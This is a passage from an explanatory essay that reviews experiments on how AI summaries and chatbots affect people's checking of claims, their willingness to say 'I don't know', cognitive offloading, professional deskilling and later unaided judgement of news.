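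That may be because many people already know that travellers take melatonin. The surrounding links probably mattered too. Across the study, search extracts that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no", and people overwhelmingly preferred to click on the "yes" extracts. On a page with more "yes" than "no" extracts, a summary's false claim that melatonin doesn't work would have been easier to notice than a false recommendation of traction.

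Bink and colleagues hoped that the copilot would help people resist the wrong summary. It drew on lateral reading and SIFT, Caulfield's checking routine, and prompted people to say how they would decide whether a source was reliable. It had access only to what they typed to it, not to their searches or results. Of the 92 people who had the copilot, 89 used it, for an average of about five exchanges and three minutes.

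Some users liked the copilot's approach. "It made me think rather than just searching without thinking," one wrote. Others wanted an answer, and one told the copilot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Another user believed that a secure web connection was a sign of a trustworthy site, a misconception that a coach might correct.

The copilot group's accuracy was nearly 14 points lower than the links-only group's and nine points higher than that of the group shown only the wrong summary. Bink and colleagues write that the copilot group matched the links-only group, since the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real loss of nearly 14 points. The nine-point improvement could also be chance.

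The copilot may have failed because it used up people's time, and many seem to have discussed how to check the claim instead of checking it. The researchers had told them to expect a study of about seven minutes. Most talked to the copilot before searching, and fewer than half then opened any search result.

Across the study, people who opened a result were right 62.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for those who didn't. That gap overstates the benefit of opening results, because the links-only group opened the most results and had no wrong summary to mislead them.

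### People who check everything and people who check nothing

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied what makes people check an answer. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but some participants saw a chatbot answer that named the Anopheles mosquito, which is a group of species. Participants could click a button to open ordinary Google results, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited.

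On all six questions, 82 people visited websites other than AI tools, while 63 never did. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether people checked. Checking apparently depended on personal habit rather than signs of error, which fits Wineburg and Ziv's argument that a wrong answer often looks the same as a right one.

People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit other websites. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the task, so part of the link may exist because people checked, found mistakes and then lost trust. People who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot often rejected correct answers.

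Visiting more websites didn't predict accuracy, but the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, which limits what this result shows about source comparison. Consulting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy overall, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot was right. A second AI therefore mostly helped people accept correct answers and didn't clearly help them catch wrong ones.

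Tone also mattered. Participants whose chatbot used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who had a neutral chatbot.

All the participants probably checked more than they would at home, where very few people open the pages a summary cites. The experiment paid them for right answers and gave them a button for checking. The researchers also removed anyone who rushed through the task and agreed with the chatbot every time, and those people may have relied on it most.

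### Losing "I don't know"

A reader who can't judge an answer can still decline to believe it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI makes people less willing to do so. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them.

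The researchers deliberately chose details that people seldom write about online and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the questions when they had no AI and 3% when they could ask it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised the average from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

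In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI Overview does. Some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table's figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two rows.

| Share of questions | No AI | AI advice shown | No AI, money at stake | AI advice shown, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
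| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Right | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |
| Wrong | 38% | 92% | 34% | 79% |

Without money at stake, the advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 34 of those points replaced answers that would otherwise have been "I don't know", and the other 20 replaced answers that would otherwise have been right.

Letting people win or lose 10 cents on each answer helped a little. At those stakes, a person should answer only if she is more than 50% sure, but people who saw the AI's advice still answered nearly every question. Their results imply an average loss of about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without AI.

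Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was bad, following it can't have been a sensible way to save effort. But participants had no way of knowing that this model was bad at these questions, and many had presumably used chatbots that are usually right, so trusting it on a film detail was not obviously foolish. The experiments compared AI with no AI rather than with a page of links, so they can't show that links would have worked better.

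Low catch rates also appear outside medical questions and cases where people expect to search. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested people who consulted a chatbot on reasoning tasks. Futurism reports that in an experiment with 359 people, participants followed the chatbot's right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time, a catch rate of about 20%. Rewards and time pressure changed how well people did overall, but faulty advice still made them less accurate.

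People do respond to errors they can see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more failures used it less. But a faulty diagram is easier to spot than a wrong date, so people may learn much less from factual errors.

### When accuracy makes up for less checking

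Even readers who notice no errors are better off with summaries if the summaries are wrong less often than the readers would be with links. For people who are bad at comparing sources, summaries don't need to be especially accurate to meet this condition. In Bink and colleagues' study, 34% of people who had only links got the question wrong.

How accurate would summaries have to be to do better on those questions? Bink and colleagues didn't test a correct summary, so the answer depends on how many people would still go wrong after reading one. Suppose that 20% would. A wrong summary left about 57% of people with the wrong answer, so summaries would break even with links if they were wrong 38% of the time:

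0.38 × 57% + 0.62 × 20% ≈ 34%.

If 30% of people would still get the answer wrong after reading a correct summary, the break-even error rate falls to about 15%. Shaw and Nave's participants rarely rejected right answers, which suggests that the true break-even rate is closer to the earlier, higher figure.

Google's 9% error rate in Oumi's test is below both of these figures, though it comes from different questions. The share of health summaries that contained a harmful claim, 22.2%, falls between them. So on straightforward factual questions, better accuracy probably makes up for less checking for most people. The case is weaker for complicated health questions, and weaker still for disputed news, where the summaries in NPR's test did worse than links.

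Recent models may be more accurate than these experiments suggest. Marcoccia and colleagues found that three newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got the film details right, although all three failed the hardest question. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that chatbots had answered badly, but found that current models could answer most of them. If accuracy keeps improving, readers may become even less careful. But at worst they would catch no errors, so sufficiently accurate summaries would still leave most people better off.

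Skilled readers have more to lose from AI summaries. A hypothetical fact checker who first meets a wrong answer on 20% of questions and catches 90% of those errors ends up wrong on 2% of questions. If summaries made her catch only 5% of errors, they could be wrong no more than about 2.1% of the time for her to stay as accurate. A summary with a 9% error rate could therefore help an average reader but make the fact checker less accurate, unless she kept her habit of checking.

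An average error rate also doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. A system that gets one answer in ten wrong has a 10% error rate whether the mistake is about a film or a drug dose. Someone who rarely checks could reasonably rely on summaries for film questions and still open a hospital's page for a drug dose.

### When everyone reads the same mistake

The formula covers one reader at a time, but it also matters whether readers make the same mistakes. Suppose five friends separately look up a question using links, then go with the majority answer. With the invented figures from the first table, each friend ends up wrong 14% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time.

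Now suppose the friends all read the same summary, which is wrong 10% of the time, and each catches 5% of its errors. Each friend alone is wrong only 9.5% of the time, which is better than with links. But when the summary is wrong, nearly all of them believe it, so the majority is wrong about 10% of the time and asking friends no longer helps.

The real difference is smaller, because people who use links often open the same top results. In Aslett and colleagues' study, those who searched for "engineered famine" tended to find the same unreliable sites. AI answers also vary with the product and the wording of the question. Still, if two chatbots learn from the same pages, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. That may be one reason consulting a second AI didn't clearly help participants in Yazan and colleagues' study catch wrong answers.

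A shared mistake is also easier to correct, because a single correction can reach everyone who asks later, whereas a false story on dozens of websites may stay there for years. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions its summaries had gotten wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said that some of its answers had already changed. But a company can fix only the errors it knows about. DuckDuckGo told NPR that it asks users to flag bad answers, which works only if some users notice the errors.

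## What experiments on cognitive offloading show

The concern that AI summaries erode source-comparison skills is based on the idea that people lose a skill, or never learn it, when software does the work for them. Most experiments on that idea use other tasks, such as remembering facts, solving fraction problems or writing code.

### Why effort might matter

If the parent whose child bumped her head compares the pages herself, she learns about head injuries and also practises comparing sources, a skill she could use next month on a claim about vitamins. An AI summary might teach her the same facts, and perhaps more, but it doesn't give her that practice.

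In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Shiri Melumad, a marketing professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that people understand a topic more deeply when they have to open links, read pages and put the material together themselves. Melumad calls this extra work "friction". A summary does this work for the reader and makes learning passive.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two further ways that skipping the effort might do harm. People used to getting answers in seconds may start to feel that ten minutes of unaided work is unreasonably long, which makes them more likely to hand over the next task as well. They may also never find out what they can do alone, and so give up on tasks they could have finished.

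The rival account is that offloading frees people's effort for something better. A pupil with a calculator can skip the long division and think about which numbers to divide. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which pooled the results of many earlier studies. They linked the use of language models to moderate or large gains in students' achievement and knowledge, and to moderate gains in reasoning. The article calls this evidence provisional, partly because nobody has yet followed students for long. Higher achievement also supports the rival account only if the students took their tests without AI, since the software may otherwise have produced some of the gains.

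The effect of AI summaries depends largely on how people use the time they save. A parent who gets an answer in ten seconds could spend the next ten minutes talking to a nurse by phone or watching television.

### Remembering less of what a computer has saved

Psychologists asked similar questions about search engines long before chatbots. In *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had people type trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. People who believed the computer would erase the statements recalled more of them afterward than people who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

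The study became famous as evidence that Google weakens memory, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. One of its experiments found that hard trivia questions made people slower to name the colour of words related to computers, supposedly because they were already thinking about looking up the answer. Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce that result in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Schooler and Storm (2021) reproduced the finding about saved statements, but only when people had reason to trust the computer to save them.

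The evidence still supports the modest claim that people put less effort into remembering something they expect to be able to look up, which is usually sensible. The folder result may matter more for source comparison. Someone who forgets a fact but remembers reading it on a hospital's website can go back there, while someone who read it in an AI summary may have no such source to remember. This is speculation, since Sparrow and colleagues tested memory for computer folders, not publishers.

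### Web links against AI summaries

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) is the largest comparison of learning from links with learning from summaries, with seven experiments and 10,462 participants. In most of them, people learned about an everyday topic from either an AI system or ordinary Google links, then wrote advice about it to a friend. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,104 people researched how to plant a vegetable garden. They could search or ask questions for as long as they liked.

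People who used ChatGPT spent less time learning and felt that they had learned less. They also put less thought and time into the advice they wrote, and felt less strongly that it was their own. The advice was shorter, less factual and more like everyone else's.

Melumad and Yun ran a second experiment, with 1,979 people, to test whether ChatGPT had simply given people less information. Participants could type only one query. Everyone then received the same information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The people who read the summary still developed shallower knowledge by these measures.

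In a third experiment, both groups used Google to learn about healthier living, one from ordinary results and the other from an AI Overview. Again, the group that saw ordinary results wrote richer advice, so the difference wasn't specific to ChatGPT. In a fourth experiment, people rated that advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on AI summaries less informative and less helpful, and said they would be less likely to follow it.

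Melumad and Yun also tried a chatbot that displayed live web links beside its summary. The links didn't help, because people who had read the summary weren't motivated to open them. Google users behave similarly when they see an AI Overview.

The experiment with identical facts is the most useful for the offloading argument, because the main difference between the groups was whether someone had already put the material together for them. But how much participants wrote is an imperfect measure of how much they knew. A person who knows a lot about vegetables may write three lines because she doesn't care much about an imaginary friend's garden, and participants' pay didn't depend on how good their advice was. Later experiments used topics that mattered more to participants and found similar results. The people who read summaries also spent less time learning, so links may help because people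 spend longer on the topic, not because they compare pages.

A smaller study makes the second possibility more plausible. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to research one of four familiar debates, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot built on GPT-5 mini. Before and after their research, they listed arguments for and against and explained their own position.

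| | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed afterwards | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Quality of reasoning (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Average time spent with the tool | 5 min 29 s | 7 min 59 s |

Neither difference in learning was statistically significant. The chatbot users spent about two and a half minutes longer on the task, whereas the people who read summaries in Melumad and Yun's experiments spent less time than those who used links. The two sets of results are consistent if learning depends on time spent on the topic. The chatbot users may also have done well because the researchers had asked for arguments on both sides, which gave the users a reason to request both from the chatbot.

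Yu and colleagues designed the study to detect moderate differences, so it could have missed a small one. Their results are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 0.4 arguments for search to an advantage of about 0.8 arguments for the chatbot. Most participants lived in South Africa and had a university degree, and many probably already knew the main arguments about school uniforms.

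Divekar, Guerra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox*, also found no broad difference in learning. They gave 20 university students ten minutes with Google to learn how either the internet or the power grid works, and ten minutes with ChatGPT to learn about the other. Outside experts graded the essays students wrote afterwards. Twenty people are too few to rule out a real difference, but the study gives some support to the idea that students shift their effort to other tasks. With Google, they worked at finding and combining sources. With ChatGPT, they worked at saying what they didn't understand and asking precise questions about it, which is a useful skill but doesn't help them check whether the answer is true.

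### ChatGPT against Wikipedia

People can also learn more from an AI summary than from something a human wrote. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested what people remembered after reading about historical events that most Americans don't know well. In the first of two experiments, 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919. Half read a ChatGPT text of about 500 words, and half read a text adapted from a University of Washington blog post. Those who read ChatGPT's version answered more factual questions correctly.

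This experiment favoured the AI, because the researchers had given ChatGPT the questions and answers and told it to include the necessary facts. In the second experiment, with about 1,900 people, they prepared the texts first and then chose questions that readers could answer from any of the texts. They also replaced the blog post with edited Wikipedia articles and added a second event, a student protest movement that began in 1968. The AI's advantage was again 0.48 standard deviations, which means that the average reader of an AI summary does better than roughly two-thirds of the people who read the human text.

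Karell and colleagues think the AI summaries may work because they are easier to read, with sentences that tended to be shorter than Wikipedia's. Telling people that AI had written the text made no significant difference, and the benefit held across levels of income, education and digital literacy. Participants took the tests right after reading, so the results don't show what they remembered later.

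This doesn't contradict Melumad and Yun, because the two teams compared different things. Everyone in the history experiments read one finished text on each event, without having to find, choose or reconcile pages. The experiments therefore show that ChatGPT explains things clearly, but they don't test whether people lose anything when it compares sources for them. A parent might remember more from an AI summary about head injuries than from one hospital leaflet, yet understand the subject less well than if she had read three leaflets.

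One result shows that factual recall has little to do with judging sources. Karell and colleagues also had ChatGPT write summaries with a conservative or liberal slant. People who read these did better on the factual questions than people who read Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version tended to do best. The questions didn't test whether anyone had noticed the slant. A reader can learn every date in a biased account correctly and still be misled about what happened.

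### Taking the AI away

Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it come closer to measuring unaided skill. In the best known, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. They report that, compared with students who practised maths without AI, those who used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did better during practice but scored 17% lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers reduced the harm.

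*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found something similar among adults. The study recruited 52 software engineers who regularly used the programming language Python but didn't know Trio, an add-on for running several tasks at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

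Engineers who had used AI scored 17% lower, a gap of about two grades, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. According to The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, the largest gap was in debugging, or finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. People comparing sources have a similar experience when they find that two pages disagree and have to work out why.

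Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. In three of them, engineers asked the AI for explanations or asked it conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, they relied on it to write or fix the code, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Only about 26 people had the AI, so each average comes from a handful of engineers. The engineers also chose how to use it, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

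This experiment studied people learning something new, so it provides little evidence about whether engineers who already knew Trio would forget it. Shen and Tamkin also cite research by Wiles and colleagues in which AI acted as an "exoskeleton" for consultants without technical training. The consultants could do more data science with AI, but not once it was taken away. This isn't evidence of skill loss either, because they had never acquired the extra skill.

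Liu and colleagues tested abilities that most adults already have. Americans solved fraction problems in two experiments and answered reading questions in a third, taken from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance test. For most of the session, half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The whole session lasted about 15 minutes.

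| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. As a result, they excluded 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the second experiment they chose participants by a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap fell from 17 points to 6.

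Six points is still a real difference, but it probably isn't decay in the usual sense, because adults don't forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. More likely, some of the participants who had used GPT-5 missed the warm-up that the others got from solving problems, or resented having to work after it had been doing the work for them. Nobody's pay depended on right answers, so participants lost no money by giving up. The higher rate of skipping in two of the experiments fits this explanation.

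In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for people who had never had AI. The groups had started with similar scores, which makes the comparison more convincing, but people again chose how to use the AI.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They cite a trial by André Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI showed lasting losses. Those students were studying the material for the first time, so the losses may mean that they never learned it properly.

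### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence of skill decay in trained professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard quality measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen.

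Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in colonoscopies without AI, adenomas were found in 28.4% of patients before the doctors were exposed to AI and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of six percentage points. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

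This was not an experiment, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in the clinics, such as a heavier workload. Doctors may also have started using AI for certain kinds of patients, which would have changed the mix of patients examined without it. Adenomas are much more common in people over 60, but differences in age or sex don't seem to explain the fall. After the doctors' exposure to AI, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 0.73 times what they had been before. Adjusting for age and sex lowered that figure to 0.69, a slightly larger fall.

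Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may still have known how to recognise an adenoma but looked less carefully without AI because they had grown used to waiting for a mark on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues say only that AI exposure "might" reduce detection, and suggest that it affects doctors' behaviour. Lost skill and lost attention have the same effect on the patient, but attention would probably be easier to restore.

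Another study of AI in colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, seems to have had a better result. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study "a reassuring signal". So even for this one procedure, researchers don't agree that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Why surveys can't settle it

Michael Gerlich's survey study *AI tools in society* (2025) found that people who used AI more frequently scored lower on measures of critical thinking and did more cognitive offloading. In *The impact of generative AI on critical thinking* (2025), a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, people in office and professional jobs reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used AI at work.

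Gerlich's correlation could arise even if AI had no effect on anyone. To take invented figures, suppose 100 people enjoy checking things and average 70 points on a test of critical thinking, while another 100 dislike it and average 50. If 30 of the first group and 70 of the second use AI heavily, the heavy users will average

(30 × 70 + 70 × 50) ÷ 100 = 56 points,

and the light users will average 64. AI has changed nobody's score, but a survey would find that heavy users think less critically. Researchers can adjust for age or education, but they rarely have a good measure of how much someone liked thinking before AI came along.

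Lee and colleagues' result has a different problem. People hand over part of a task in order to put less effort into it, so a drop in effort is expected. The survey doesn't show how well the same people would do if they had to work without AI.

### From fractions to sources

Source comparison has something in common with all these tasks, but the experiments take away more practice than everyday searching with AI Overviews does. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, participants could hand over all but the last three problems. AI Overviews take away far less practice, perhaps two chances to compare pages in two weeks on Agarwal and Sen's figures. A student who does all her research through a chatbot is much closer to the engineers who let AI write their code.

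People practising maths or coding are also more likely to find out what they did wrong than people checking claims online. A wrong fraction gets corrected and faulty code usually fails, but someone who believes a false claim about a supplement may never find out. This is probably one reason so few students learned to investigate websites from years of using search engines. If unguided practice teaches little, people won't lose much skill by doing less of it, and the maths and coding results will overstate the harm to ordinary searchers. Those results are a better guide to what might happen in a course on checking sources, where a teacher corrects mistakes and students could let AI do the exercises.

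Knowledge of a subject may also matter, as it did for the pupils who were impressed that Exxon Mobil funded a climate website. If AI summaries leave people with shallower knowledge, as Melumad and Yun found, even people who know how to look for sources may find it harder to judge them. Judging sources may become easier if the summaries help people remember basic facts, as Karell and colleagues found. The net effect could well differ between beginners who need a clear introduction and people who already know the basics.

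The loss of persistence may not carry over to checking sources, although it seems the most likely result to do so because checking a claim begins with deciding to bother. When Agarwal and Sen hid the Overviews, people opened more pages. Most never noticed the change, so they had less reason to feel frustrated than someone whose assistant disappears in the middle of a task. The few delayed tests of how people judge news claims are a more direct guide than experiments with fractions to whether people get worse at working out which page is right.

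## Whether unaided judgement declines after AI help

In three recent experiments, people judged news or online rumours with AI help, then later judged new claims without it. Two of the experiments are less closely related to source comparison than they first appear.

### Getting worse and falling behind

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a formal measure of skill loss, the "skilling effect". It is the difference between how well people do without AI after a period of AI help and how well they would have done if AI had never helped them. A negative result counts as deskilling.

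The result can be negative even when everyone has improved. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, practised on more puzzles, and then worked without AI again. During the practice, some had no AI, some could buy AI help cheaply, and others had to pay more for it. By the end, people who had practised without AI were solving 1.95 more puzzle items a minute than at the start, compared with 1.32 more for people with cheap AI. The skilling effect of cheap AI was therefore 1.32 − 1.95 = −0.63 items a minute, although the people who used it had become faster. (The evidence for the gap is weak, since it passes only a lenient statistical test.)

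People learning to judge news with AI could improve and still fall behind those who practised without it, so a negative skilling effect doesn't by itself show that their judgement declined.

*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) argues that researchers should wait months before the final test and use new claims about topics people didn't practise. None of the three experiments had a delay that long, but all of them included new claims.

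### A month with a persuasive chatbot

The best-known of the three studies is the MIT Media Lab's *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain for online sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4, each with three stages.

1. They judged whether four news items, each a photograph with a headline, were real or fake.
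2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

The chatbot used OpenAI's GPT-4o and was instructed to persuade people of the right answer. It searched Google for the headline and checked the image for signs that it was computer-generated. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed their minds in 81% of conversations, and accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points.

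Without the chatbot, people's accuracy on new items at the end of the session fell by 15.3 percentage points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the loss was on fake items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points. The change on real items was about three points and could easily be due to chance. Each person judged only four new items at the end of a session, so the overall fall is about 0.6 of an answer per person.

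### Before the session and after it

The 15-point fall is measured from the week 0 score, which was taken at the end of the first session, after people had talked to the chatbot. MIT News, however, described it as a decline "compared to before the study started".

The test at the start of each session gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because nobody had used the chatbot before week 0, and by week 4 nobody had used it for two weeks. Accuracy on this test fell by 6.8 points between those weeks, though the true change could be anything from a 15-point fall to a rise of nearly two points. In week 2, accuracy was 3.4 points higher than in week 0, but that could also be chance.

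There is good evidence that people did worse right after their third chatbot session than right after their first, but only weak evidence that they had become worse by the time they came back two weeks later. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness caused at least part of the larger fall, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

Tiredness could plausibly explain the decline, since a session took about 40 minutes and could involve 36 exchanges with the chatbot before the final test. By week 4, people were doing this for the third time, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. But if they had just grown lazy and started calling everything real, they should have got more of the real items right, and they didn't. They seem to have become worse at telling real items from fake ones, either because they had lost some of the ability or because they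 were looking less carefully.

### What could have caused the fall

The study had no group that went without AI for the month, so Rani and colleagues can't tell what would have happened to people who judged headlines three times without it. They acknowledge this and recommend that future studies include one.

The fakes may also have been harder to spot in week 4. The researchers used only 49 items in the whole study, and their statistical model accounted for differences in people's ability but not in the items' difficulty. If they drew each person's items at random from the whole pool, the difficulty should have roughly evened out across weeks. If they gave each week its own set, a few unusually convincing pictures in the last set could have produced much of the fall.

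Dropout is a smaller problem. Of the 105 people, 28 left early and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks. The analysis uses the same remaining 67 people throughout, so the fall can't be due to a change in who took the test. But people willing to spend two hours discussing headlines with a chatbot may not be typical of people who use AI for news.

The researchers started with 55 items and removed six because the chatbot misjudged them. This makes the 21-point benefit of using AI look larger than it would be with an assistant that sometimes makes mistakes. It may also have made people more dependent, because the chatbot was right about every item in the study and they had little reason to stay alert. Anthis and colleagues found that people used an AI tool less after seeing it fail more often, so a less reliable chatbot might have done less harm to people's own judgement.

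The participants' comments don't settle the matter either. Rani and colleagues sorted the 67 people into five types, including "Dependency Developers", who gradually let the AI do the work, and "Growing Skeptics", who distanced themselves from it. They quote the same participant, who admitted to having been "fairly passive", as an example of both types. They also counted words that suggested agreement with the chatbot and found that people agreed more over the weeks. But the list included "ok" and "sure", which a bored participant might type just to finish.

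### Judging a picture by its looks

Even if AI did cause the fall, the study tested a different skill from source comparison. The fake items were computer-generated imitations of news photographs and their captions. A participant could spot one by vertical reading, such as looking for odd hands or strange lighting, or asking whether the caption sounded like something a newspaper would print. The chatbot's instructions stated that the user couldn't look up information or read its sources.

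In one conversation that the paper reproduces, the fake item described the World Economic Forum in Davos as a place where the world's wealthiest discuss "further exploitation of global financial systems". The participant was 60% confident that it was fake. Over several exchanges, they asked who runs the Forum, how rich its founder is and whether it has a political agenda. The chatbot defended the Forum each time, but never mentioned the picture or told the participant that the item was fake. The participant ended up 75% confident, which counts as an improvement, but had learned nothing about how to recognise other fakes.

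Another participant complained in week 0 that the chatbot didn't cite its sources. By week 4, the same person said it had taught them the value of checking a story against many credible sources, and that a story found on only one site was probably false. This is close to what teachers of lateral reading advise. But participants in the test had to judge stories from only a headline and a picture, so someone who had learned this lesson could not use it.

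### Four ways to check a rumour

In a second experiment, reported in *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had 961 Americans evaluate claims that they could look up, taken from fact-checking sites. One true claim was that the language-learning company Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. Althea is a fact-checking assistant that retrieves evidence from the web and uses a language model to organise it.

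In the first session, people worked in one of four ways.

- **Summary.** Althea gave a verdict straight away, with a short account of the evidence and links to sources. People could explore further if they wanted to. This is the condition most like an AI Overview.
- **Exploratory.** People chose which aspects of a claim to investigate, such as its source, existing fact checks or opposing views. Althea fetched the material and asked for their opinion at each stage before it gave an overall verdict.
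- **Self-search.** People checked the claim on their own and explained how they had done it.
- **Random News.** People read unrelated news and received no help with checking.

About ten days later, the researchers invited everyone back for a test without Althea. The table shows the share of correct answers. The later figures cover only the people who returned, and only claims they had not seen before.

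| | First session | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Exploratory | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Self-search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Random News | 58.9% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of AI help worked well while people had them. Before the session, 38% of people were right about the Duolingo apology, compared with 93% of those who had a summary. Ten days later, people who had used Althea judged new claims about as well as people who had read unrelated news. The differences of 0.6 and 2.7 points were not statistically significant.

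The 84.0% figure measures people with Althea's verdict on the screen, and the 60.8% figure measures the same kind of people without it, so the drop isn't evidence of lost skill. The Random News group is a better guide to how well Althea's users would have judged new claims if they had never used it. Compared with that group, Althea's users showed no sign of having lost skill, but they hadn't learned to judge claims better either.

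The test was also poorly suited to detecting a decline. People used Althea in a single session, which is unlikely to erode a skill built up over years. With about 150 people returning in each of these groups, the test could have missed a real difference of a few points.

### Scores that fell without AI

Churina and colleagues also asked some people about the same claims again. Among those who came back, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 57.5% in the Summary group and from 84.1% to 58.3% in the Exploratory group. Both groups still did better than the Random News group, at 49.3%, so some people had probably remembered what Althea told them. The advantage disappeared on new claims, where they had no earlier answer to remember.

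The Random News group's score on these repeated claims fell 8.9 points from 58.2%. This group had never used Althea, so AI help in the experiment can't have caused the drop. They may have lost interest, or something about the second session may have made it harder.

Part of the fall among people who used Althea would have happened anyway, but testing only those people would not have revealed this. The same problem may affect the MIT study, where the score at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points over four weeks. The two studies used different claims and tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

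Churina and colleagues are more hopeful about habits. They report that the Exploratory group used many more ways of checking in the first session and were still doing so ten days later. Their measure doesn't support the claim that the behaviour lasted, because it records how much people's behaviour changed after the first session but not whether it went up or down. In the first session, the Exploratory group's use of the five checking strategies rose by 1.39 to 1.53 standard deviations compared with the Random News group. The later change was about 1.35 to 1.55, and a full return to old habits would have produced similar figures.

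### Did searching alone build a skill?

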